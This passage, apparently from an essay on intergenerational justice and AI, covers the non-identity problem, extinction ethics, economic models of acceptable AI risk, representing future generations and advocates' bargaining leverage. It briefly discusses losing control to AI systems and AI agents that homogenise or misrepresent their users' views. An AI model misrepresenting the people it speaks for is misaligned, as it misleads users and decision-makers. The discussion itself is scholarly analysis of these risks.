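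A harm that leaves no later generations is even harder to deter. Suppose each worker pays 1 for the care of the old and later receives care worth 1.5 if there is a next generation to provide it. Paying in is worthwhile as long as the chance of a next generation is above two thirds. Workers would therefore still pay in if each generation took a 10 percent risk of being the last, although the scheme would then have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten generations. A selfish generation would give up at most 0.15, a tenth of the value of that care, to remove its own risk.

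AI could also weaken the links between generations. The daughter's threat works because her parents need her. If machines could nurse the old, funded by taxes on AI companies, the old would lose much less by disappointing the young. Kulveit and colleagues describe how workers and citizens could lose leverage in the same way.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a bad decision now often does not make future people worse off, though it seems obvious that it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* calls his analysis central to the field.

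Suppose a parliament can hand public administration over to AI systems quickly or slowly. The quick plan saves money for decades, but officials lose the skills to check the systems, and by 2130 nobody can change the systems' rules. The two plans lead to different jobs in different towns, so people meet different partners, or have children with the same partner a month later. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm. After a few generations, almost nobody would exist under both plans.

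Ines, born in 2130 under the quick plan, has a comfortable life but no say in how the state treats her. She objects to what parliament did. But she would never have existed under the slow plan, and her life is well worth living, so the quick plan did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nor did it make any of her contemporaries worse off, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

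The non-identity problem is harder than the worry that people who do not exist cannot have rights. In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy says he thinks that worry is not serious, because people will have rights once they are born and we already have a responsibility not to violate them. Burying a bomb with a 150-year timer is wrong even though none of its victims is alive today. Most philosophers think the non-identity problem also has an answer, but they disagree on what it is.

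Parfit's own answer was that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. On this view, the quick plan is worse than the slow one even if it is worse for nobody. González-Ricoy describes another answer, which gives rights to future persons as a type rather than to particular individuals. People living in 2130 would then have a right to a say in government, and the quick plan would violate it whoever they turned out to be.

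Others keep the idea of a victim but change what counts as harm. On this view, parliament harmed Ines by putting her in a bad condition, whatever the alternative would have been for her. In *On Axel Gosseries's What is Intergenerational Justice?*, Unruh (2024) suggests that harm-based answers are more promising than they may seem. In *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, Cormack (2019) starts from the idea that principles of distribution must be justifiable to everyone who will live under them. On that approach, parliament can wrong Ines if she could reasonably object to the principle it followed, even if its decision left her no worse off.

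The economist Richard Howarth offers the answer that fits most easily into pluralist politics, in a 1992 article on what he called the chain of obligation. We have duties to children who are alive now, whose identities we can't change, and they will have the same duties to their own children, and so on. We wrong today's children if we leave them a world in which they can look after their own only by making great sacrifices. The complaint therefore belongs to people who already exist and can make it themselves. The argument is weaker for distant harms, because a harm that starts in three hundred years does not make it harder for today's children to raise theirs.

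The non-identity problem matters less for AI than for nuclear waste. If companies lost control of an AI system in the next ten years, most of the victims would be people alive today, and there would be no puzzle about whether it made them worse off. The problem mainly concerns lock-in, in which the first generation may live well while later generations suffer.

### When the losers never exist

None of these victims would exist after human extinction. González-Ricoy's reply about future rights does not help, since the people who would have held those rights would never be born. They are possible people, whose existence depends on what choices are made. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a complaint on their behalf.

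Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), used a contractualist theory, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. People who never live cannot reject a principle, so they cannot be wronged by extinction. She also denied that the loss of civilization and knowledge makes extinction wrong in itself. On her view, the losers from an AI catastrophe that ended humanity would be existing people, who may die early or in pain, or suffer from knowing that nobody will follow them.

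Johann Frick agreed, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), that we have no duty to create people because they would be happy. But he thought we still have reason to preserve humanity because it is valuable for its own sake, as many people think a species or a great work of art is. People who value humanity this way will want it to last, though not necessarily to be as large as possible. On this view, extinction would be a great loss even though it would wrong nobody in particular.

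In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considered how people already alive depend on their successors. He asked readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He also considered a world in which nobody can have children and the last people grow old. He expected that many activities would seem pointless in both cases, such as looking for a cancer treatment that will take decades to develop. People's confidence in what they are doing depends on the expectation that others will come after them. Long-term investments depend on future people too. The company that built the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, has a 99-year concession, and many of the passengers whose fares will repay its costs have not been born.

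The three views differ on whether a peaceful extinction would be bad. If people gradually came to prefer AI companions to families and stopped having children, and nobody suffered, Finneron-Burns would find no wrong in it. Frick would see a loss, and Scheffler would doubt that the last generations could be as content as this scenario requires.

A fourth view, the total view in population ethics, counts every happy life that never happens as a loss. Since humanity could last for millions of years, extinction would on this view be vastly worse than a disaster that killed 99 percent of people. Most people do not start from this view, but their opinions shift easily. In a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term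 consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

On Frick's view and the total view, humanity's survival can gain influence only the way wilderness has, through living people who care about it. Finneron-Burns's view doesn't require this altruism, because everyone alive has a selfish interest in not dying.

### What the living would pay to prevent a catastrophe

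Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this selfish interest is large. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

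They next list measures such as alignment research, better laboratory safety and monitoring of waste water for new germs. They estimate that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. US government agencies already put a money value on saving a life when they regulate roads or pollution, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021 was $7 million. At that figure, the lives saved would be worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

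The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Counting only living Americans, the program breaks even at about 0.08 points, so the margin is narrow. They consider 0.5 points more likely, and with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate they get benefits over 20 times the cost.

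The argument is much stronger for AI alone. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of the total. At the values they use, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by 1 in 50,000. Even someone who strongly doubts Ord's 10 percent estimate could think the spending worthwhile.

So extinction is not mainly a problem for future people. Shulman and Thornley give another reason why living people neglect it. Everyone benefits a little from a safer world, but anyone who works for it bears a large part of the burden. Tenants and toll-road owners organize because each has a lot at stake in one decision, and a few of them can win it. Three hundred million people who each face a 1 percent risk are harder to organize, though they can read about the risk and vote, which people not yet born cannot do.

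Shulman and Thornley warn against relying on the total view in politics. A government that took it seriously would sacrifice almost anything for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care, and would soon lose voters' support.

### Where the interests of the living and the future part

Shulman and Thornley's example of a conflict is a refuge, a shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would do a great deal for humanity's future but little for most people alive today. If they held 10,000 Americans and had a 1 percent chance of being needed in the next decade, they would save 100 lives on average, worth $700 million at the figure above. If Americans were each willing to give $5 a year out of concern for the future, the government could spend $16.5 billion over the decade. Nearly all the money for refuges would have to come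 from altruism.

Faster economic growth is another source of conflict. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for it. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six years of consumption. A 1 percent chance of death is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first. People value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

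In Jones's model, how long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, people should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and at the same annual risk they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should not start at all for either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

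His model also implies that living people will disagree. With γ at 2, people who consume half the American average would gain from AI if the annual risk is below 4 percent, while those who consume twice the average would gain only if it is below about 0.8 percent.

In a second model, people face the extinction risk once, when they adopt AI. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

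| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk if γ is 2 or more. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower chance of dying of cancer directly offsets a chance of dying in a catastrophe.

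Jones counts people born later as well as the living. Giving them more weight, through a lower discount rate, makes a planner more cautious when the gain is only wealth. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too, and with a fixed birth rate there would be more of them. In this example the lower death rate makes the whole future count about eleven times as much, so the planner would accept a one-in-eleven chance of getting it.

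This result assumes the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If a safer system could provide the same medicine fifty years later, future generations would lose very little by the delay and would avoid most of the risk. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. The losers from waiting would be the people who die in the meantime.

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch immediately or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the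 limit is 33 percent.

When people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay depends on how large the risk is and how fast it falls. These are some of Bostrom's results, without discounting:

| The risk falls each year by | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
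| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier dates, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. They may not agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the position he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that many old people would accept some delay for their grandchildren, though he thinks young people's love for their grandparents may cancel this out.

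The short delays also depend on the assumed death rate. An average of 40 years of remaining life, with a constant death rate, means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is roughly ten years rather than eight months, so waiting harms people alive today less than his table suggests.

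Delaying superintelligence harms possible people even less. Suppose someone wants only to minimize the chance of extinction. Suppose also that other dangers, such as pandemics, carry a 0.05 percent chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end them. The best launch date is then about 36 years away. The chance of extinction would be about 19 percent with a launch after eight months, 7 percent after ten years, and 2 percent after 36 years. But more than two billion people now alive would die of other causes during those 36 years, and some of them could have lived much longer with an earlier launch.

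The size of the conflict depends on how long safety research keeps reducing the risk. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can test it directly, and to slow later. If progress stopped after ten years, further delay would help nobody, so the best date for humanity's survival would be about the same as the best date for people now alive.

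## Who may speak for people not yet born

The best date to launch superintelligence may differ for people alive now and people born much later, but only the living can take part in the choice. Anyone who argues for future generations is self-appointed. Political theorists disagree about whether such a person can be a representative, and about what a representative of future generations could properly demand.

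### Why the usual tests fail

Most discussions start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who took representation literally, as making someone present again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, Pitkin (1967) distinguished four views of it. A representative may resemble the people represented, symbolize them, act in their interests, or hold a position under formal rules. The formal view has two parts. Authorization is the process by which someone gains the position, such as an election. Accountability is the constituents' power to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, usually at the next election.

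Ines, the woman born in 2130 under a government that AI systems administer, cannot vote for a spokesperson today. By the time she could vote against one, that spokesperson will have died.

Some theorists defend a form of accountability without sanctions. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge pointed out that people often do better to choose an agent who already shares their aims than to watch and sanction one who doesn't. The agent then owes them the reasons for each decision. Zwarthoed notes that we choose judges and nannies largely in this way, and suggests choosing representatives for future people the same way.

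The living would have to choose the representatives of future people. If they care too little about future people, they will choose poor representatives, and if they care enough, they don't need any. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen named this difficulty after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zwarthoed replies that a representative may change what others care about, because legislators who expect a question about 2130 will think about it beforehand. That is plausible for people who forget about the future, but less so for people who have thought about it and still prefer money now.

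### Claims that their subjects cannot answer

Michael Saward's account in *The Representative Claim* (2006) seems more promising, since it does not require an election. Saward objected that Pitkin took constituents and their interests as given, when politicians are always portraying them. In his scheme, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, a member of parliament (the maker) offers herself (the subject) to her district's voters (the audience) as the embodiment of the district's interests (the object). The referent is the actual district, which is always more varied than her picture of it.

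When a politician claims to speak for voters, they can accept the claim, ignore it or "read it back" by asking who she is to tell them what they want. Saward's example of a failed claim is that of Michael Howard, the Conservative leader in Britain's 2005 election, who portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration but did not find enough voters who recognized themselves in that description.

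An unelected campaigner can make such claims, and Setälä counts the youth climate movement's appeals to future generations among them. If a campaigner describes people in 2130 who wish we had slowed AI down, that description is the object of the claim. The referent is the people who will actually live then, and the audience is today's voters. In the politician's case the referent and the audience are the same people, but here only the audience can object, and it has interests of its own. Saward warned that a claim can silence the people it describes by speaking in their place, though it also gives them an identity from which they can answer back, which people in 2130 can do only after the decision has been made.

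Campos (2020) concludes in *Representing the Future* that, strictly speaking, nobody can represent future persons, because their spokespeople would owe duties to an entity they had created themselves and could attribute anything to it. Campos would have governments represent children instead, which does not require giving children the vote. Laws already apply to children, and many of their long-term interests are the same as those of children not yet born. A five-year-old today could still be alive in 2105, so the proposal covers much of what AI might do this century, but it offers little protection against a harm that begins in three hundred years.

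Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, prefer a weaker version of Saward's test. They ask whom we could reasonably expect future people to accept as representatives if they were able to. They compare this to a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient based on what the patient would have wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the relative can judge from the patient's past, and people not yet born have none.

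Byskov and Hyams admit that every would-be spokesperson could claim this hypothetical approval and that nobody could easily judge between them. They therefore also require spokespeople to have experienced the kind of harm that future people will face and to have a motive to help them. On climate policy, they favor communities that already suffer from floods, heat or drought. Psychologists have found that shared experience tends to produce empathy, and that empathy makes people more willing to help.

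It is hard to find people whose experience equips them to speak for future generations about irreversible AI harms. People who were refused benefits by a faulty system know something about decisions that no official can explain, and people who have lived under a dictatorship know what it is like to be unable to remove a ruler. But nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

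The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued more generally that if an arrangement is fair, it adds nothing to say that people would have agreed to it. Byskov and Hyams take no side on this. If Dworkin was right, we should ask what future people are owed before we ask whom they would choose to speak for them.

### Everyone a decision affects

Under the political theorist Robert Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, which Zwarthoed quotes, everyone whose interests a possible decision will probably affect should have the right to take part in making it. Today's decisions will affect future people, who are absent through no fault of their own, and democracies have come to regard their past exclusion of women and racial minorities as an injustice. Since future people cannot take part themselves, the argument goes, someone must do so for them.

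One objection is that the principle includes too many people. It applies to foreigners at least as clearly as to the unborn, and perhaps to animals. With one vote each, future people could also outvote the living. At about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, roughly sixteen for each person now alive. Supporters can give future people a smaller share of the vote or only a veto, but they need another principle to decide how much power future people should have.

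Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, shares the worry that people who do not exist have no actual rights or interests, and would rely on living people's concern for those who will come after them. González-Ricoy answered that future people will have rights once they are born, but that answer still depends on living people caring about them.

The economist Geoffrey Brennan questioned whether future generations need representation, observing that for about three centuries each generation has usually done better than the one before. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) answers that a dictator who feeds his subjects well is still a dictator. Progress is also not assured. People born in Germany shortly after 1933 were harmed by decisions made before their birth.

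Rose also answers Beckman's point that later generations can amend the laws they inherit. Generations overlap, so newcomers start as a minority. In a country whose median age stays at forty, people alive when a law passes will outnumber those born afterward for forty years.

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, including the constitution, to lapse after 19 years so that the dead could not rule the living. Rose thinks full independence from earlier generations is impossible. Parents who refused to pass on any values would still be imposing the value of independence, and a generation left completely free could bind the next one as tightly as it liked. Rose recommends "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we shape future people's lives whatever we do, and deliberately taking into account their later right to govern themselves. This is sensible, but it gives no method for choosing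 between two ways of shaping them.

### Trustees of the democratic process

*Representing Future Generations*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010), begins with presentism, the bias of democratic decisions toward people now alive. Thompson traces it to four sources. First, people prefer what is near. Second, democracies give special weight to the judgment of those who feel a law's effects, and in interest-group pluralism the outcome depends on the demands of existing citizens. Third, officials serve short terms and want results within them. Fourth, older voters are numerous, so laws tend to favor them over the young.

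Thompson sees some good in democracies' bias toward the present, because it makes them reluctant to sacrifice a living generation to a vision of utopia. Giving power to rulers who claim to take a longer view would be a poor remedy. According to the Blog of the APA, democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children.

Thompson proposes that the living act as trustees only of the democratic process. They would try to make sure that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions, whereas a trustee in the usual sense would use their best judgment about everything that is good for future people. A majority is competent if it can reach a sufficiently settled and adequately informed judgment, which requires working institutions. This differs from giving each later majority as much power as possible,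 since an unconstrained majority could act on a passing impulse or take control away from the next one.

The duty comes in two versions. The less demanding one adapts John Locke's rule that people may take land as property if they leave "enough and as good" for others. Under it, each generation must leave its successors at least as much capacity to decide together as it has. Under the more demanding version, each generation must give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own. This would help where today's citizens have so little control that passing on the same amount would be inadequate, but Thompson thinks it may be too demanding.

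He limits the trust to the process because the living know so little about what future people will want or need. We can't be sure that people in the distant future will want national parks or need renewable fuel. He allows that they won't want toxic chemicals or chronic disease, but they will still have to decide what to do about them and what to give up in exchange. The less we know about their needs, the more important it is that they can work out those needs for themselves. The duty also avoids the non-identity problem, because it is owed to whoever the citizens turn out to be. It leaves them free to change their electoral system, hold more referendums or replace a president with a prime minister.

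Thompson accepts that future citizens cannot dismiss a bad trustee. He would hold trustees to the requirements of a role, and other living people can check whether they meet them. This works better for a narrow role than for a broad one. Lawyers and voters can assess whether a law will be harder to change in thirty years, but not whether people then would have liked it.

Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, derives a similar duty from the idea of taking turns. Two children can divide a cake, but they have to take turns on a bicycle. Political office is like the bicycle, and a party that rigs the next election is refusing to give up its turn. Fritsch argues that the same commitment holds between generations, since no generation made its institutions alone or will be the last to need them. This gives democrats a reason to restrain themselves, but the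 unborn have no way to hold them to it.

### What trusteeship asks about AI

Thompson did not write about AI, but his principle applies to the parliament that can hand public administration to AI systems quickly or slowly. Under the quick plan, the parliament of 2130 may still have the legal power to change the systems' rules, but Ines and her fellow citizens cannot form an adequately informed judgment or get anyone to carry it out. A trustee would therefore reject the quick plan, however comfortable Ines is under it. Nobody has to guess whether she would like AI officials, because under the slow plan her generation can keep them or get rid of them.

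The same reasoning applies to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Elections might continue after the state had stopped needing its citizens' work, taxes or obedience, so holding elections would not show that people still had influence. A trustee would also have to ask whether people could still run essential services without the AI systems and whether the police would obey a newly elected government.

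Trusteeship can also count against restrictions on AI. A permanent ban, enforced by an agency that no later legislature could abolish, would take a decision away from future citizens. Thompson does permit constraints that a majority needs to remain competent. A law against any system that its users could never remove might qualify, even if the law were very hard to repeal, but an equally rigid law against AI tutors would not.

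The principle gives little guidance about a future that is safe but very unequal. Suppose that in 2130 one percent of people own nearly all the land and AI systems, and everyone else lives on an allowance. Elections are fair, and the majority could tax the owners but votes not to. A trustee of the democratic process would have no complaint unless the owners used their wealth to control the parties or what voters could find out. Thompson offers trusteeship as a supplement to theories of justice, so this would not surprise him. The trustee would also have little basis for objecting to the microbe in the earlier example if it ruined the soil but left parliament in working order.

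Extinction is a harder case for Thompson, who assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state to belong to. If there are no citizens, nobody lacks control. One could reply that extinction also ends the process a trustee is supposed to protect, but extinction is bad mainly for other reasons, including the deaths of everyone alive. The less demanding version is also weak where people have no free elections now, because it requires them to leave their children as much control as they have, which is almost none.

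In *Democratic Trusteeship* (2016), Thompson returned to the institutions that might carry out the idea.

### Rival spokespeople

Setälä sorts claims on behalf of future generations into three groups by their goals: those anyone could accept, such as a livable environment; those open to dispute, such as preserving certain cultural values; and those that are plainly immoral, such as restoring an empire. People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up both make claims about the future, and their claims do not fall clearly into any one group.

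Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping AI development in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the title is right and someone builds it, there will be no later generations. Max More warned against excessive caution in January 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen appealed to descendants more directly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), asking what world people are building for their children and their children's children. He also wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

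It helps to separate what a spokesperson says future people want from what the spokesperson says will happen to them.

| What future people supposedly want | How many would agree | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air, safe water, enough food | Almost all | How far a given policy threatens these |
| Institutions they can change | Almost all, though some may be content to obey | Whether AI systems would prevent change |
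| Medicines that AI helped to find | Almost all would want the choice | Whether delay loses the medicines or postpones them |
| Wilderness or a particular culture | Many, but not all | How much the living should give up for it |
| The largest possible population | Philosophers disagree today | Whether people who never exist lose anything |

A spokesperson can most safely claim the interests in the first three rows. Both camps can appeal to all of these interests, and they disagree about them mostly over facts.

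People born in 2100 benefit equally from a cure found in 2035 or 2045, so an advocate who wants to speed up AI for their sake has to show that delay would do lasting damage. Delay might, for example, leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer or let a worse government build the technology first.

Bostrom's illustrative figure for dangers other than AI is a 0.05 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, ten years of delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point. The delay would still be good for future people if ten years of safety work reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

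Evidence could narrow this disagreement. Researchers can measure whether the failures they find in today's models become rarer as they work on them, and whether the improvement carries over to stronger models and to situations that don't look like tests. The mixed results of the UK institute's replays do not settle whether it carries over. Pandemic experts can estimate how much AI would help defend against pandemics and how much it would help an attacker. Progress during a delay would also be informative, but only after the decision to delay had been made.

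No measurement could settle the claims in the last row. Someone who speaks for trillions of people who might live if humanity spread through space is relying on the total view. They may be right, but they are advancing a contested theory of value rather than reporting a constituency's wishes. The same applies to anyone who says future people would rather live simply without advanced AI.

### AI systems as stand-ins

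A language model could be told to answer as a citizen of 2130, and it could do so without fatigue or the need to win elections. Research on AI representatives has so far concentrated on living people, who, unlike future generations, can say whether an AI system got their views right.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents take part in debates for their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a text file, and uses the file to write opinions. It can join debates while the user is away. The agents also propose and rank joint statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had held 140 debates and gathered 2,404 opinions.

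The opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means the same, though the second figure comes from only 33 opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer files on their users were no more distinctive. Agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, which suggests that language models in general tend to default to similar answers.

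Users could correct an agent at any time, and the site emailed them weekly to invite corrections. Only 8 of 91 users of the site's own agents ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the figures don't show how many were and how many neglected to make corrections. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions "while creating the appearance of broad participation".

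An AI stand-in for the unborn would have these weaknesses and no user to interview. Whoever wrote its instructions would decide whether the simulated citizen of 2130 was grateful for fast progress or bitter about it, and the model's tendencies would shape the citizen's other views. A thousand simulated citizens might look like a large consultation but only repeat one model's output. On AI policy, the company that trained the model would also have a stake in the answer.

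Low and colleagues cite a proposed standard for faithful AI representatives: the group should reach the same outcome as if the people represented had taken part themselves. Nobody can run that comparison for people living in 2130. As a rough substitute, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1960, ask it to speak for people in 2020, and compare its answers with surveys from 2020. A poor match would be a good reason not to trust such representatives, but a close match would be weaker evidence in their favor, because advanced AI might change people's lives more than those sixty years did.

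AI systems could be more useful if asked questions whose answers living people can check. A model could search a bill for clauses a later parliament would find hard to repeal, or list the skills an agency would lose by automating its work. Lawyers and officials could verify each item, and no one would have to accept the model as anyone's representative.

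## What gives an advocate bargaining weight

A spokesperson could describe the interests of people living in 2130 perfectly and still get nothing from an AI company or a legislature. A claim has moral force if it gives listeners a good reason to act on it. The person making the claim has leverage if listeners will lose something by ignoring it. Unlike moral force, leverage also works on listeners who don't care whether they are doing right.

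The tenants, toll-road owners and churchmen in Lindblom's account had some moral claim and some leverage, so an official who gave way to them might not have known which was the reason. Future people have a strong moral claim but no leverage, so any leverage their advocates have must come from people alive now.

### What an advocate can give, withhold or impose

Voters can remove a legislator, and donors can fund a campaign against one. Workers can leave, plaintiffs can win damages, towns can hold up a building permit, and insiders can publish what a company would rather keep quiet. Advocates can also offer an endorsement, expertise or an end to their protests.

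Employees can gain bargaining weight by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board, whose stated duty was to humanity, used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Whether or not the board was right, its duty to humanity gave it nothing to offer employees who could leave.

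Lawsuits work best for people who can point to their own loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Embarrassing a company can work faster than suing it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they criticized the company. The story made it harder to recruit the people OpenAI needed, and the company dropped the terms within days.

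For people who think AI development is too fast, delay is part of the goal. It also hurts companies that compete closely. If six weeks matter as much as Amodei thinks, a company could lose its competitive position when a dispute holds up a data center for half a year.

### Why the size of the stake does not count

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide a gain that neither can get without the other. Each party's disagreement point is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

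Suppose a developer and an advocate bargain over one unit of control over the pace of AI development. If they fail to agree, the developer keeps 0.8 and the advocate gets nothing. The missing 0.2 is what a continuing fight would waste, for instance through uncertain rules. If the developer ends with a share x, the product is

(x − 0.8) × (1 − x)

which is largest when x is 0.9. The two sides share the 0.2 that the deal saves, and the advocate ends with 0.1.

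If the advocate proves that a thousand future people have the same stake in the decision, and multiplies every payoff on that side by 1,000, the product becomes a thousand times larger for every possible split. The best split is therefore still 0.9 for the developer. Nash intended this. Payoffs in his theory record only how a party ranks outcomes and gambles, and multiplying them all by 1,000 changes none of the party's choices. An impartial judge who added up everyone's welfare would instead maximize x + 1,000 × (1 − x) and give the advocate everything.

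Suppose instead that the advocate can hold up the developer's next data center, which cuts the developer's disagreement point to 0.4. The developer then ends with 0.7. In general, the developer's share is

(1 + developer's disagreement point − advocate's disagreement point) ÷ 2

and the advocate gets the rest.

| Situation | Developer without a deal | Advocate without a deal | Advocate's share of the deal |
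|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No leverage, but a thousand times the stake | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A delay that costs the advocate nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A delay that costs the advocate 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| A delay that costs the advocate 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| A delay that the advocate values at 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

A campaign gives an advocate no bargaining weight if it hurts both sides equally. It gives the most when its supporters value the delay for its own sake, because they can then accept the talks failing.

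The model is too simple in several ways, some of which matter here. Conviction does help an advocate who already has some leverage. Delay costs the campaigner in the fourth row 0.2, perhaps in lost wages and legal fees. If that person came to care a thousand times more about the outcome while the fees stayed the same, the cost would be almost nothing relative to the stakes, and the share would rise from 0.2 to just under 0.3. Greater conviction alone could never raise it above 0.3. The campaigner would also have to find a way to hurt the developer more, which people who will risk prison for a cause may well do. An advocate with no means of delay still gets 0.1, however much they care.

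Fear can also weaken an advocate's bargaining position. If the first bit of influence matters far more to the advocate than the rest, so that the payoff grows with the square root of the share, an advocate without leverage gets a share of only 0.07. People who dread leaving with nothing tend to settle for less, and people who fear extinction may do the same.

The model also has only one developer. With several developers, an advocate may gain a lot of control over one company without changing much in the world. Anthropic's six-week delay, by Lifland's estimate, is an example.

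Moral force can still matter by changing what the developer wants. Suppose the developer comes to value the advocate's share half as much as its own. Its payoff from a deal is then x + 0.5 × (1 − x), and the same method gives the advocate 0.2. The advocate would get the same share if a delay cut the developer's disagreement point to 0.6. Persuasion can therefore help the advocate as much as a fairly serious threat, if people can be persuaded to that extent.

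### Experiments on leaving something behind

Economists and psychologists have tested this with games in which one group's choices affect the next. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, divided players into groups of five, which they called generations. The first group got a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow.

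In 20 games where each player decided alone, 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a pool, and none had one by the fourth group. In another 20 games, the five players in each group voted by proposing an amount, and everyone received the median. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

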